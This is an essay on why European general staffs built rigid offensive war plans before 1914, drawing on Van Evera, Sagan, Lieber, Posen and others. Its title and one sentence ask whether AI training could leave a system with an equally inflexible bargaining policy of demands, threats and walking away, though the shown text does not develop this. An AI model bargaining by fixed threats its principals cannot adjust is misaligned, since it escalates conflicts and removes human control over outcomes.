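# Why military organizations built rigid offensive war plans, and whether AI training could build rigid bargaining policies

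## The war plans of 1914 and the puzzle they pose

In August 1914 Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia and France went to war within days of one another. Each followed a war plan, prepared in peacetime, for assembling, moving and using its forces at the start of a war, and each plan opened with an attack. Most of the attacks failed within weeks, with enormous casualties, and in the west the armies then dug in for years of trench fighting. Historians and political scientists have asked ever since why professional officers who had studied modern firepower planned to attack into it, and why their governments had so few alternatives in a crisis. Many of their answers concern how armies, as organizations, train, plan, protect their own interests and carry out complicated routines.

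### Staffs, railways and doctrine

A general staff is a permanent body of officers that prepares for war in peacetime. Matthew Seligmann's *Pre-war Military Planning* (2019) describes how states set up these bodies in the nineteenth century to assess possible enemies and plan campaigns in advance. Prussia's Great General Staff, under the elder Helmuth von Moltke, won much of the credit for the victories that unified Germany in 1871, and other powers copied it. The defeated French adopted both the Prussian staff system and mass conscription. According to Oliver Stein's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021), the German staff drew up deployment plans, gathered intelligence on foreign armies, studied past wars and expected to lead the troops in the next one. The Prussian War Ministry controlled the size of the army, so the staff could plan for more divisions than the ministry was willing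 to raise.

The continental powers kept only part of their armies in uniform. Young men served for two or three years, went home, and remained liable to recall as reservists. Mobilization meant calling those men up and moving the enlarged army to the frontier. Reservists collected rifles and kit at a depot and joined their regiments. Trains then carried the regiments to stations near the border, where the armies assembled before marching off. Mobilization multiplied the French and Russian armies by about 2.5 and the German and Austro-Hungarian armies by about 2.8, according to figures from the historian Niall Ferguson that the political scientist Stephen Van Evera cites in his lecture notes, *The Origins of the First World War, Part I*.

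Men, horses and guns all had to share a limited number of railway lines, so staff officers wrote the timetable years ahead. They also counted the days mobilization would take, since an army that assembled first could attack one still getting off its trains. Evgenii Sergeev reports in *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (2014) that the Russian staff estimated its own mobilization at sixteen to eighteen days in 1911 and thirteen to fifteen in 1913, compared with twelve for Germany and sixteen for Austria-Hungary. Russian troops from the Caucasus and Central Asia needed forty days.

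Doctrine is a military's general teaching on how to fight, from which it draws its plans. The two can differ, as they did in France. *Pre-war Military Planning (France)* (Cosson 2014) shows that the French doctrine of *offensive à outrance*, attack to excess, was largely a way of training conscripts quickly, with simple drills that ended in a bayonet charge. The French war plan mostly fixed where the armies would assemble, leaving doctrine to guide how they would fight. Joseph Joffre, the general responsible for the plan, later said his only preconceived idea was a determination to attack with everything he had.

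### The German, French and Russian plans

German planners faced France on one side and Russia on the other, and feared what a long war would do to an industrial economy that depended on imports. Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of staff, proposed a solution in a memorandum of December 1905. Nearly the whole army would march through Belgium and the Netherlands, around the French border fortresses, and destroy the French army southwest of Paris about forty days after mobilization. The troops would then turn east. Schlieffen reasoned that France could be beaten quickly because it had less room to retreat than Russia. Russia had also just lost a war to Japan and gone through a revolution, so he could discount it for a while. His successor, the younger Helmuth von Moltke, kept the sweep through Belgium but left the Netherlands neutral, as a "windpipe" for imports in a long war. He also assigned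 eight more divisions to Alsace-Lorraine. Because his armies now had to pass through a narrower strip of Belgium, he planned to seize the fortress of Liège by surprise at the very start. From about 1910 German intelligence could see that Russia was mobilizing faster, which undercut the assumption that Germany had time to defeat France first, but the staff kept the plan and pressed for a bigger army.

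France's Plan XVI, of 1909, kept a central mass of troops ready to counterattack wherever the Germans came. In 1911 General Victor Michel, then the army's senior general, formally warned that the Germans might march through Belgium, which French officers had suspected since 1904. His colleagues soon judged his views too defensive, and Joffre replaced him. Joffre received authority over both command and planning, which the Republic had until then kept separate. Plan XVII, of 1913, placed the armies for an early offensive and left its timing and direction to him. France would not violate Belgian neutrality before Germany did, partly because British support might depend on that restraint, so the obvious place to strike first was the difficult ground of Lorraine. The French counted on a simultaneous Russian attack on Germany and on a fighting spirit that they thought German soldiers lacked.

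In 1910 Russia's staff adopted a defensive plan that concentrated the armies well back from the border, but some generals objected. Mikhail Alekseev wanted to march on Budapest and Vienna, while Iurii Danilov wanted to strike East Prussia during the sixty days or so in which he expected the main German force to be busy in France. The 1912 compromise, mobilization schedule 19, called for both attacks and sent the armies forward before mobilization was complete. It had two variants. Under A, four armies would attack Austria-Hungary and two would attack Germany. Under G, one of the four would move to the German front if Germany turned on Russia first. Staff officers correctly thought G was less likely. Roads to the Great War's *What Was Russia's War Plan in 1914?* (2019) confirms that Russia carried out schedule 19, though it treats the 1910 plan as a first version of the same schedule. Van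 Evera's notes call the Russian plan number 20.

### Three forms of rigidity

Writers on 1914 often call these plans rigid. The word covers three different conditions, and a plan can suffer from one without the others.

Sometimes nobody has prepared an alternative. Until 1913 the German staff kept a second plan, the Great Eastern Deployment, for sending the army against Russia. Moltke then cancelled it, which left the chancellor no timetable for a war in the east alone. After that, Stein writes, Germany could not in effect fight Russia without fighting France first, whatever the dispute was about.

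In other cases an alternative exists, but switching to it would be disastrous. Suppose half an army is on trains heading west when its government decides the danger is in the east. The trains can turn round, but the guns, horses, food and men that left different depots on different days would be scattered along the wrong lines, and the enemy would finish assembling while staff officers wrote a new timetable.

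A plan can also be rigid because one step triggers the next. Van Evera explains that the German army could not mobilize and then wait at the frontier, as an army in principle can, because its plan required a surprise attack on Belgium immediately after mobilization began, and because Germany's lead in readiness would be brief. The German government therefore could not have mobilized as a warning without starting a war.

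By these tests the German plan was by far the most rigid. Joffre had wide freedom to choose his attack, though he showed little interest in considering whether to attack at all. The Russians could respond to what Germany did, but both variants of their plan assumed a war against Germany and Austria-Hungary together. All three armies meant to attack, but they had closed off their options to different degrees, and explaining why they planned to attack does not necessarily explain why some plans were more rigid than others.

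### Why an attack was a strange choice

Over the previous thirty years armies had re-equipped with weapons that made it far more dangerous to cross open ground. Repeating rifles firing smokeless powder, which spread after the French Lebel of 1886, let a soldier shoot faster and farther without giving away his position. Machine guns had become reliable by the 1890s. Barbed wire held attackers in place under that fire. Railways carried the attacker to the border, but once fighting began they helped the defender more, because he could bring up reserves by train while the attacker advanced on foot, away from his railheads. Artillery could help either side. A French battery of four 75-mm guns could put 24 to 32 shells on a target in one burst, and French officers trusted that such fire would let their infantry advance.

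Recent wars had shown some of this in practice. In South Africa (1899–1902), Boer farmers pinned down British regulars with rifle fire, and French officers argued over whether this was a colonial oddity or a warning. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5 was harder to dismiss. Waves of Japanese infantry died in the barbed wire at Port Arthur, and foreign observers in Manchuria described a battlefield that looked empty because everyone on it was dug in, indecisive engagements, and fighting that went on day and night for weeks.

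Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that Europeans largely overlooked these lessons, along with those of the American Civil War and the Russo-Turkish War of 1877–78, and that every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913. The second claim is better supported than the first. Cosson's observers reported the trenches, the losses and the indecision in detail, and he concludes that nobody could then dismiss the experience. Stein finds that the Germans rewrote their infantry regulations in 1906 and gave the field army much more heavy artillery so that it could break strong positions. The evidence was also more mixed than it looks now. Japan had won by attacking, which German officers took as support for what they already believed. The Balkan Wars of 1912–13 were mobile and deadly, and well-supplied guns played a decisive part in them.

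Officers planned attacks even though they knew the losses would be terrible, so ignorance is not the main explanation. Some of their reasons had nothing to do with how armies work. Germany had enemies on two sides. Russia had promised France in 1892 to field at least 700,000 men if Germany attacked, and a Russian army that stayed deep inside its own borders would have been little help to France. Such circumstances explain why one state or another might want to attack, but they do less to explain why all the continental powers chose to attack at the same time, or why a staff as careful as Germany's would discard its only alternative deployment plan.

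### What historians dispute

Historians disagree most sharply about the Schlieffen Plan. For decades they treated the 1905 memorandum as the blueprint for 1914 and the end point of fifteen years of steady thinking. They had little other evidence, because Allied bombers had destroyed the German military archive at Potsdam in April 1945. Copies of many planning papers survived in Soviet hands, and historians gained access to them after the Cold War.

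Using this new material, Terence Zuber argued in 1999 that "there never was a 'Schlieffen Plan'". His best argument is that the memorandum called for 96 divisions in the west, 82 of them on the right wing, when Germany had only 72 in all. Zuber reasoned that no serious planner would base a campaign on 24 divisions that did not exist, so the memorandum must have been written to get more troops from the War Ministry. He adds in *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan* that in August 1914 the original belonged to Schlieffen's daughters, who kept it with the family photographs.

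Seligmann writes that Zuber's main conclusions have not won wide acceptance, though nearly everyone now accepts that German planning did not develop in a straight line from 1891 to the operations of 1914. Some historians reply to Zuber that Schlieffen would have formed the missing divisions from the surplus men called up at mobilization. Terence Holmes and Robert Foley agree with Zuber that Schlieffen tried many ideas and was more flexible than the old account allowed, but they regard the memorandum as a real plan for a time when Russia was severely weakened. Gerhard Gross published further documents in *There Was a Schlieffen Plan* (2008). Zuber's *There Never Was a 'Schlieffen Plan'* (2010) dismissed Gross's account of them as cursory and inaccurate.

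Holmes makes another argument that matters more for the question of rigidity. As Michael Belil explains in The Strategy Bridge, Holmes argues that Schlieffen meant the great western offensive for a war against France alone, and that in a two-front war he would have waited and counterattacked. Schlieffen wanted 48.5 corps for the march through Belgium. Moltke sent 34 and relied on surprise and speed to make up the difference. If Holmes is right, Moltke created the inflexible plan of 1914 by applying an old plan to a situation it did not fit. Either way, the eastern deployment was still cancelled in 1913, and the plan still included a surprise attack on Liège.

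Historians have also largely given up the idea that German generals expected a short war. Stig Förster's research persuaded Seligmann that almost all of Germany's military leaders, except Schlieffen, expected a long one. Stein is more cautious and finds that belief in a short war was still widespread among Schlieffen's pupils and in the War Ministry. Moltke, at least, had grave doubts, but he kept the plan because it might work and because, if it failed, Germany would still hold the mines and factories of Belgium and northern France. His decision was a gamble, but a more reasoned one than the older picture of deluded generals suggests.

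Scholars have proposed several organizational causes for what remains unexplained about the war plans of 1914. Van Evera stresses a shared belief that attackers had the advantage. Others point to the autonomy, resources and prestige that officers as a group stood to gain from offensive plans. A third explanation is that planning staffs worked out of reach of anyone who could correct them. A fourth is that timetables and rehearsed routines limited what governments could order in July 1914. The fifth is tight coupling, a design in which each step quickly forces the next, which scholars later studied in the command of nuclear weapons. These causes also bear on whether training could leave an AI system with an equally inflexible bargaining policy, meaning the rule by which it makes demands, concedes, threatens or walks away. The answer depends partly on which of these causes made the 1914 plans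 rigid.

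## The belief that attack had the advantage

In his 1984 article, Van Evera argues that soldiers and civilians across Europe believed attackers had the advantage when defenders actually did. He called this belief the cult of the offensive, and thought it created or worsened many of the dangers that historians blame for the outbreak of war in 1914. Joffre had also written in his memoirs of a cult and a mystique of the offensive, and admitted that there was something a little unreasoned about it.

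### Who held the belief

The evidence for this belief is mainly what people said at the time. Schlieffen and the younger Moltke both repeated that attack was the best defence. Clément Fallières, the president of France, declared that only the offensive suited the temperament of French soldiers. In Britain, General Haking promised that the offensive would win "as sure as there is a sun in the heavens", even though the British army had recently faced entrenched riflemen in South Africa. Russia's war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, said in 1909 that Russia's enemies were preparing rapid and decisive blows, and concluded that Russia must do the same. Even some Belgian officers wanted to attack, arguing that the great powers might otherwise ignore their country.

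Civilians also expected a short war. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, spoke of a "brief storm", and the French deputy Émile Driant predicted that the first great battle would decide everything. Many Germans thought weak states would side with a threatening power rather than combine against it. Moltke therefore hoped to frighten Belgium into letting his armies through, and officials in Berlin hoped that German strength would keep Britain neutral. Popular Darwinism, which held that nations grow or die, also assumed that attack had the advantage, since a nation that can defend itself easily has no need to grow.

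Quotations like these show that the belief existed, but not how many people disagreed. General Michel disagreed and lost his post. Some believers also held a subtler position than the slogans suggest. Friedrich von Bernhardi, a retired German general whose books sold widely, conceded that defence was the stronger form of fighting on the battlefield, but held that the offensive was far superior in the conduct of a war as a whole because the attacker chooses the place and the moment. An officer could therefore read the reports from Manchuria accurately, accept that a frontal charge against trenches was deadly, and still plan to invade.

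### Foch's arithmetic

Ferdinand Foch, who taught at the French staff college and later commanded the Allied armies, held that any improvement in firearms was bound to strengthen the attack, and that this was easy to prove mathematically. In his proof, as Van Evera reports it, 2,000 attackers face 1,000 defenders. If each man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 2,000 bullets and the defenders 1,000, a difference of 1,000 in the attackers' favour. With rifles that fire ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000.

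| | One shot a minute | Ten shots a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds a minute from 2,000 attackers | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Rounds a minute from 1,000 defenders | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Difference, Foch's "balance" | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Ratio of attackers' to defenders' fire | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Illustration: attackers hit during four minutes in the open, at one hit per 50 rounds | 80 | 800 |

The difference grows only because Foch multiplied both numbers by ten, and the ratio stays at two to one. He showed only that the larger force fires more bullets. If the 2,000 men were in the trench, the same calculation would favour the defence.

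He also counted the bullets fired without considering how many hit. Defenders lie in a trench or behind a bank, while attackers have to stand up and cross open ground. How long the crossing takes depends on the distance and on how fast a loaded man can run, and a better rifle changes neither. The last row of the table illustrates this with invented but plausible figures. Suppose the attackers spend four minutes in the open and the defenders score one hit for every 50 rounds. At one shot a minute each, the 1,000 defenders fire 4,000 rounds and hit 80 men, 4 per cent of the attacking force. At ten shots a minute they fire 40,000 rounds and hit 800 men, or 40 per cent, and few units keep going after losses like that. The attackers shoot back with twice as many rounds, so they would inflict equal casualties if one round in 100 hit, but men who are running and shooting at heads above a parapet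 will not come close to that.

The French could have made a better argument based on artillery. If shells kept nine in ten defenders from firing, losses in the illustration would fall back to 80. A serious case for the attack therefore depended on whether the guns could find a trench and how long they could keep its defenders from firing, but Foch's calculation leaves out both questions.

Foch knew about recent wars. In the preface to *Des principes de la guerre* (1911), he noted that grenades, sheltered communications and other methods of siege warfare had reappeared, and that soldiers sometimes lived for days close to the enemy. He also noted that at Mukden in Manchuria, armies of no more than 330,000 men each had fought along more than 100 kilometres for about ten days. Other officers argued that morale could make up for firepower. One Frenchman claimed that the offensive doubled the energy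 of the troops, and British officers wrote that modern conditions had raised the value of moral qualities. *Unjustly Accused*, an article written to defend Foch's reputation, puts French casualties at just over 210,000 by the end of August 1914, after less than two weeks of fighting. They included 4,778 officers, a tenth of France's total.

### Five dangers of a strong offence

A false belief about tactics would explain those casualties. To explain the war itself, Van Evera needed a theory of how states behave when they think conquest is easy, and he drew it from political scientists such as Robert Jervis. Van Evera lists five dangers:

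1. Foreign policy becomes more aggressive. Conquest is cheaper, and a state that cannot rely on its own defences wants more territory and more allies to be safe. Alliances widen and tighten, so a local quarrel pulls in more countries.
2. Mobilizing or striking first pays better, which tempts each side to act before the other does.
3. Temporary advantages matter more. A state that expects to fall behind its rivals has a reason to fight while it is still ahead.
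4. Diplomats take bigger gambles. They present opponents with accomplished facts, because the gains seem to justify the risk, and the opponents react faster and harder because the loss threatens them more.
5. Governments keep their plans and forces more secret, since an enemy who learns them can do more damage.

*Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) uses the same arithmetic to explain the temptation to strike first and the fear of falling behind. Suppose one state outnumbers another by two to one, and a surprise attack or a few years of rearmament would reverse the ratio. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to conquer, the reversal changes little, because neither state could conquer the other before or after it. If an attacker needs only one and a half times the defender's strength, the reversal changes which state can conquer the other. The easier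 people think conquest is, the more small differences in strength and timing seem to matter.

Germany's fear of Russia fits this pattern. Russia's programme of 1913–14 aimed to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent over four years. Foreign Secretary Gottlieb von Jagow later recalled that in May 1914 Moltke told him Germany's enemies would be so strong within two or three years that he did not know how he would cope with them, and urged a policy aimed at provoking an early war. A general who expected German trenches to hold against a much larger Russian army would have worried about Russia's growth but would not have seen it as a reason to start a war.

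The 1998 article doubled the list of dangers to ten, adding, among others, faster arms races and more frequent failures in negotiations. It also claims that a mistaken belief in easy conquest causes the same ten dangers as conquest that really is easy, because governments act on what they believe. That claim is essential to explaining 1914, because on Van Evera's account conquest was actually hard.

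It is uncertain how well the general theory holds up outside 1914. Van Evera tested it on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States, and found support in all three. James Fearon, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, a paper first presented in 1995, judged the record of European wars "decidedly mixed". He thought two facts favoured the theory. The great powers have kept the peace since nuclear weapons made conquering one another nearly impossible, and states that share a border have fought much more often than states that do not. But he also pointed out that easy conquest might make governments more careful, since they could then lose everything in a war. Van Evera accepted the logic but replied that very few leaders in history have reasoned that way, and Moltke in 1914 was not one of them.

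### From the belief to rigid plans

Van Evera uses the same belief to explain why governments had so few options. The belief affected what the plans covered, how many there were, and how much governments stood to lose by departing from them.

German planners assumed that France would attack if Germany fought Russia, and that Germany's best chance came in the first weeks, while its enemies were still assembling their armies. They thought they could beat France sooner than Russia because it was closer, and that British troops would arrive too late to matter. Given those assumptions, a march through Belgium was the sensible response to almost any major war. Van Evera calls the Schlieffen Plan disastrous, but prudent in the world German planners imagined. He argues that if they had known how strong defence was, they would have done better to keep the elder Moltke's later plan for a limited attack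 in the east and a defensive stand in the west.

The belief that attack had the advantage reduced the number of plans because staffs worked out only the options they thought were safe. An officer convinced that a weakly held frontier invites disaster has no reason to write a timetable that leaves one weakly held. Years later, the lack of such a timetable looks to his minister like a technical limit of the railways, although it began as the officer's judgment about what the enemy could do.

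The belief also made improvisation more dangerous. An army that changes direction at the last moment spends some days in disorder and leaves part of the border open. If defense has the advantage, a few entrenched divisions can hold that border while the staff reorganizes the trains, but if attack has the advantage, the same few days could lose a province or the war. Generals who told their governments that a change was impossible could therefore cite a military danger as well as railway disruption, and Van Evera concludes that the belief gave planners more power to hold statesmen to prepared plans.

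The same belief led German planners to require an attack as soon as mobilization began. They thought their army could not survive on the defensive against the combined numbers of France and Russia, and they needed Liège only because the offensive depended on the railways there.

This account covers all three forms of rigidity, but the support for it is uneven. Van Evera writes only that the inflexibility "may have reflected" offensive assumptions. He says there is little direct evidence of why Russian officers prepared no partial mobilization, and he infers their reasons from their opinions on other subjects. Comparing countries raises a more serious problem. If belief in attack made plans rigid, Joffre's plan should have been among the most rigid, but it was the loosest of the three. The timing also fits poorly, because the German staff kept its eastern deployment plan up to date until 1913,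 when the belief had been spreading for about twenty years. The cult of the offensive explains why planners wanted to attack and how a change of plan came to look suicidal. To explain why Germany in particular was left with a single plan, one must also consider its position between two enemies, its dependence on Liège and the staff's own decision in 1913.

### Did the offensives serve allies?

Two years after Van Evera's article, the political scientist Scott Sagan (1986) argued in *1914 Revisited* that the thesis leaves out states' political goals. States that wanted territory had a use for offensive plans. So did states that wanted only to protect an exposed ally, because they could not help a distant ally by defending their own borders. Russia had to threaten Austria-Hungary to protect Serbia, France had to threaten Germany to help Russia, and Germany had to be able to attack Russia to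 help Austria-Hungary. Sagan concedes that there would have been much less pressure to strike first if every power had adopted a defensive doctrine, but he argues that promises to defend allies would then have done little to deter attacks on them. He points to 1938 and 1939, when a France committed to defence could do nothing useful for its allies in eastern Europe as Germany took them over.

The Russian case supports him best. Sergeev notes that Russian historians explain the rather premature attacks of August 1914 by the tsar's loyalty to his obligations to allies, while British and American historians put more stress on the Russian command's miscalculations. The encyclopedia entry *Tannenberg, Battle of* likewise attributes the strategic risks Russia took in East Prussia to the need to keep France in the war until Russia could bring up its full strength. An attack made to keep France in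 the war can succeed without gaining ground, provided it ties down German divisions that would otherwise be marching on Paris. A Russian staff could therefore have ordered one while knowing what machine guns would do to the attacking troops.

Sagan also thinks Van Evera exaggerates how hopeless the attacks were. He agrees that Plan XVII was likely to fail, but the German offensive avoided the French fortresses by design and came close to Paris in September 1914. He thinks no period wholly favors attackers or defenders, and that it is more useful to ask how large a superiority an attacker needs at a given time. By 1998 Van Evera was measuring the balance in much the same way, and using "offense dominant" to mean only that conquest was easier than usual. The two still disagree about the Schlieffen Plan. Van Evera says it came close to success only because the French attacked into Alsace-Lorraine,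 and that they would have smashed the Germans at the frontier if they had stayed on the defensive.

Van Evera's 1984 article had already partly answered the argument from alliances by treating the tightness of the alliances as one effect of the belief that attack had the advantage. France could not let Russia lose because it expected to be next. The British ambassador in Paris reported this reasoning during the crisis, writing that the Germans would turn on the French if they beat the Russians. A government that trusted its own defences could have let an ally face the consequences of a reckless policy, or at least threatened to. This explanation fits France and Russia well, since both were big enough to defend themselves for a long time. It fits Serbia less well, and Van Evera later acknowledged the tension when he wrote that offensive forces can be needed to defend allies.

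Germany is the hardest case for Sagan. If its offensive was meant to protect Austria-Hungary from Russia, the army should have gone east. Instead, the only plan left in 1914 sent nearly all of it against France. Sagan explains the choice by Russia's slow mobilization, Belgium's failure to secure Liège against sudden capture, and uncertainty about what Britain would do. These circumstances made an attack in the west look feasible, but they do not show that it was necessary. German planners thought it was because they doubted that they could hold France off while they dealt with Russia.

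Jack Snyder, a political scientist, had published his own account of the offensive plans alongside Van Evera's. Van Evera credits him with observing that Germany's war plans suited its policy badly, because many German leaders hoped to expand by brinkmanship without a general war, but the plans turned mobilization into invasion. Sagan thought the plans followed from political commitments, while Snyder thought they got in the way of policy and traced them largely to the interests of officers. The two debated this in the next issue of *International Security*, in an exchange that the Belfer Center lists as *The Origins of Offense & the Consequences of Counterforce*. The second half of the title refers to a 1980s debate over whether the United States should build nuclear weapons able to destroy Soviet ones. Van Evera had used 1914 as a warning against such forces. Sagan drew nearly the opposite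 lesson, that offensive forces can make a promise to defend allies believable.

Commitments to allies explain why Russia attacked and a good part of why France did. They explain much less about why Germany did, and Germany's plan had the fewest alternatives.

### Did German leaders expect an easy war?

In *The New History of World War I* (2007), Keir Lieber denied that the Germans believed attack had the advantage. He argued that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open". They wanted to dominate the continent, expected a long and bloody struggle, and did not misjudge modern warfare. A summary of the article, reproduced in Schools History's *Lieber (2007) on new Primary Source materials*, lists the cult of the offensive and the short-war illusion among the ideas that do not fit the record.

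Much of Lieber's evidence comes from Stig Förster's work on the German General Staff. The elder Moltke had concluded that railways now gave every power the rapid deployment that had favoured Prussia in 1870, that this would help defenders, and that nobody was likely to repeat that quick victory. Schlieffen and his staff had the same worries, and Lieber finds no sign in Schlieffen's war games of an attack that reliably beat France. Senior officers wrote to one another that if the first campaign failed, a long and enormously expensive war of attrition would follow. Some of those who understood this best also pressed hardest for war. Lieber adds that officers in Berlin celebrated the news of Russian mobilization because it let Germany present itself as the victim, which they would hardly have done if they had feared that every lost hour might be fatal.

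Stein has better sources than Van Evera on whether German planners expected a short war. Van Evera quotes the Kaiser telling soldiers that they would be home before the leaves fell, and a Bavarian diplomat's report that the General Staff expected to defeat France in four weeks. Rulers say such things to departing troops, and diplomats pass on what officers want them to hear, so internal staff papers are stronger evidence of what planners thought. Stein's more cautious reading still leaves opinion within the staff divided, which supports Van Evera's argument much less than a shared mistaken belief would.

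But expecting a long war is different from thinking that defence is stronger. By Lieber's account, German officers designed the opening offensive to seize as much ground as possible before the attrition began. That plan assumes that attackers can take a great deal of ground in the first weeks, and that whoever takes it will be better off for years afterwards. This is a more modest form of the belief, but it could still make a staff impatient to move first and unwilling to write a defensive plan. Lieber's argument also concerns German leaders, so it does not address Foch's arithmetic or the French drill regulations, and the word "cult" fits French officers best.

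Van Evera had tried to protect his argument from disputes over German intentions. If Germany wanted war, he wrote, the belief that attack had the advantage encouraged it to think that it could win, and if it did not, the belief made the crisis harder to control. That reply answers Lieber's claim about German aims, but not his claim that the generals saw modern war clearly, since the belief could not have encouraged them if they did not hold it. Jack Snyder defended the older theory in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber 2008). For Germany, the most defensible version of the thesis is probably narrower than the original. In this version, the staff knew that an attack might fail and would bring heavy losses, but they thought that standing on the defensive meant certain defeat in the end. They never tested that second judgment as carefully as the first.

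### A sincere belief that suits the believer

A generation of officers who believed that attack was best belonged to organizations that gained size, prestige and independence from the idea. Van Evera (2001), in *Militarism*, a draft book chapter, explains how such officers could sincerely believe it, through a process he calls blowback. An army has to persuade civilians to pay for it, so its spokesmen stress how hostile the neighbours are, how much force can achieve and how easily. They want money and soldiers, and most would rather avoid war. But they repeat the case in speeches, books and lectures to cadets until the army believes it too. A lieutenant who learned it as fact in 1890 may still believe it when he writes war plans in 1910.

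People check unwelcome conclusions more carefully than welcome ones, which helps a belief like this persist. Foch's calculation contains an elementary error, and it probably lasted because few of his listeners wanted to find it. Promotions can also shift average opinion at the top without anyone changing his mind, as when command passed from Michel, a doubter, to Joffre, an enthusiast.

The idea of blowback deserves better evidence than it has. Van Evera reports, from what he calls a back-of-the-envelope count, that armies in most countries have been no keener on war than civilians. The exceptions include Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia before 1914 and Japan before 1941, where officers pressed for war and had also been unusually active in shaping public opinion. He infers that these armies had come to believe their own message, sets them aside, and concludes that soldiers have no built-in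 taste for war. The reasoning is a little circular, because he uses the theory he is defending to exclude the cases that would count against him.

In *Airpower and the Cult of the Offensive* (1998), John Carter, a US Air Force major, proposed a test for telling a cult of the offensive from an honest mistake. Military organizations usually prefer to attack, for understandable reasons, and that preference alone does not amount to a cult. To call it a cult, one has to show that the weaknesses of the offensive were visible at the time, that the organization had a chance to consider them, and that it rejected reform anyway. Carter also warns about hindsight, because archives tend to preserve people whose predictions turned out to be right, while equally confident people who were wrong in some other direction are forgotten.

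By Carter's test, the French army comes close to having a cult of the offensive. Its observers described the trenches of Manchuria and Foch included the details in his preface, but its senior generals still rejected Michel's views as too defensive. The German army is a doubtful case, because it changed its regulations and artillery to deal with strong positions, and its chief of staff doubted his own plan.

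Officers who sincerely believed in the attack would make the same arguments in private letters as in public, whether their army had weighed the evidence fairly or had talked itself into a convenient conclusion. Van Evera conceded in 1998 that the roots of these illusions were "obscure". A better test than the private papers is whether officers drew different lessons from the same battles when their careers and budgets did not depend on the attack.

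## Why military organizations tend to prefer the offensive

Officers may well draw the lessons that suit their careers and budgets, but that does not explain why attack should suit them better than defense, since an army can also grow by building forts. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen used organization theory, the study of how large bodies such as companies and ministries behave, to explain the preference for attack. He compared this explanation with a rival one, that governments choose the doctrine their position among other states requires, and tested both on France, Britain and Germany between the world wars.

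### What officers gain from attacking

A large organization divides a job into small tasks and trains people to do each one in a set way. This works well until something unexpected happens, so managers try hard to avoid surprises. For example, companies sign long-term contracts with suppliers, and ministries defend their share of the budget.

Armies have more trouble with surprises than most organizations do. They exist to fight, but they may go decades without a war. An army corps can number 90,000 people, and few countries have the land or the money to exercise one as a whole. A fully realistic exercise would kill some of the people in it. In war, an army also faces an enemy that is trying to destroy and deceive it.

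Posen returned to this problem in a 2016 essay. Fay (2016), in *Exploring the Politics of Military Doctrine*, lists the five sources of uncertainty the essay covers: domestic politics, possible interference by officials who control the money, the mixed motives of the army's members, the lack of realistic practice, and the army's task of destroying another army. Doctrine helps with all of them. It signals to allies and enemies that the army is ready, shows officials what resources it needs, gives commanders a common idea of how to fight, and gives soldiers a reason to serve. A doctrine can do most of this without being right. An army fighting its first battle in forty years is probably better off with one agreed method than with several good ones its troops have never practised together.

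The agreed method could be defensive, but attack has an advantage for planners because the attacker chooses the place and the moment, as Bernhardi noted. A staff can work out the first moves years ahead and rehearse them, and the enemy has to respond instead of carrying out his own plan. A defender has to prepare for several possible attacks and wait to see which one comes. The attacker's advantage does not last long, because planners control less of the war as their army advances. The German army laid extra track on its own side of the Belgian border before 1914, but it could not do so on the Belgian side or reliably stop retreating troops from blowing up the railways.

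Planning to attack also justifies a bigger army, because the attacker usually needs to outnumber the defender at the point of attack and has to bring guns, food and ammunition forward as he advances. Zuber reads the 1905 Schlieffen memorandum, which included 24 divisions that did not exist, as a request for a bigger army.

Van Evera explains that officers care so much about the size of the military because their careers depend on it. A government lawyer can leave for a private firm, but few people outside the army will pay for an infantry officer's skills. Most officers also have to retire in middle age because there are few top commands, so a growing army can save a career. Van Evera cites a 1971 study by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, which found that in every year since the Second World War the American military had asked for 25 to 35 per cent more money than the president and Congress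 thought adequate. In 1934 Suetsugu Nobumasa, a Japanese admiral, said even war with the United States was acceptable "if it will get us a ...".

Offensives also give officers prestige and independence. A successful attack can win a war, which brings more prestige than a defence that may only prevent defeat. An attack depends on speed, secrecy and detailed preparation, so officers have good reasons to keep ministers away from it. It also moves the fighting onto foreign soil, away from the ministers' own voters. A slow defensive war gives civilians time to ask questions, change their aims or negotiate.

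Officers can have these motives without wanting a war. Van Evera quotes a tsarist officer who complained that war "spoils the armies". An officer with that view could still plan attacks, even if he hoped never to carry them out.

### Interests and threats

Balance-of-power theory starts from the fact that there is no authority above states to protect them, so each government watches its rivals' strength and adjusts its own forces. Posen builds on this theory to argue that governments often leave the army alone when they feel safe and pay close attention to it when they do not.

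He compared the two theories on whether a doctrine is offensive, defensive or deterrent, how well it fits foreign policy, and how readily it changes. A deterrent doctrine threatens to punish an attacker.

| Feature of doctrine | Organization theory | Balance-of-power theory |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or defence | Officers prefer attack because it gives them more control, larger forces and more independence | States prefer attack if they want conquests, lack dependable allies or expect to grow weaker. Satisfied states with allies can defend and wait |
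| Fit with foreign policy | Often poor, because officers keep civilians away from their plans | Better when danger grows, because ministers begin to check |
| Change | Rare, and usually the result of defeat or outside pressure | More likely when danger grows, because ministers demand it |

In the second theory, civilians are mainly responsible for changing doctrine. According to *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime* (Gallo, 2018), civilian leaders try to change it when a rival grows stronger, a major new technology appears, or defeat starts to look likely. They lack the expertise to do it themselves, so they need help from a maverick, Posen's term for an officer who disagrees with his colleagues.

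The Royal Air Force wanted bombers, which would let it fight a war without taking orders from the army or the navy. As the German air force grew, ministers demanded fighters to protect the country. The air staff resisted, and Van Evera, citing the historian Williamson Murray, reports that as late as May 1940 it tried to close the production lines for Spitfires and Hurricanes, the fighters that won the Battle of Britain a few months later. The ministers prevailed with the help of a maverick officer, Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command. The case fits both theories, because officers preferred the offensive weapon and frightened civilians made them build the defensive one.

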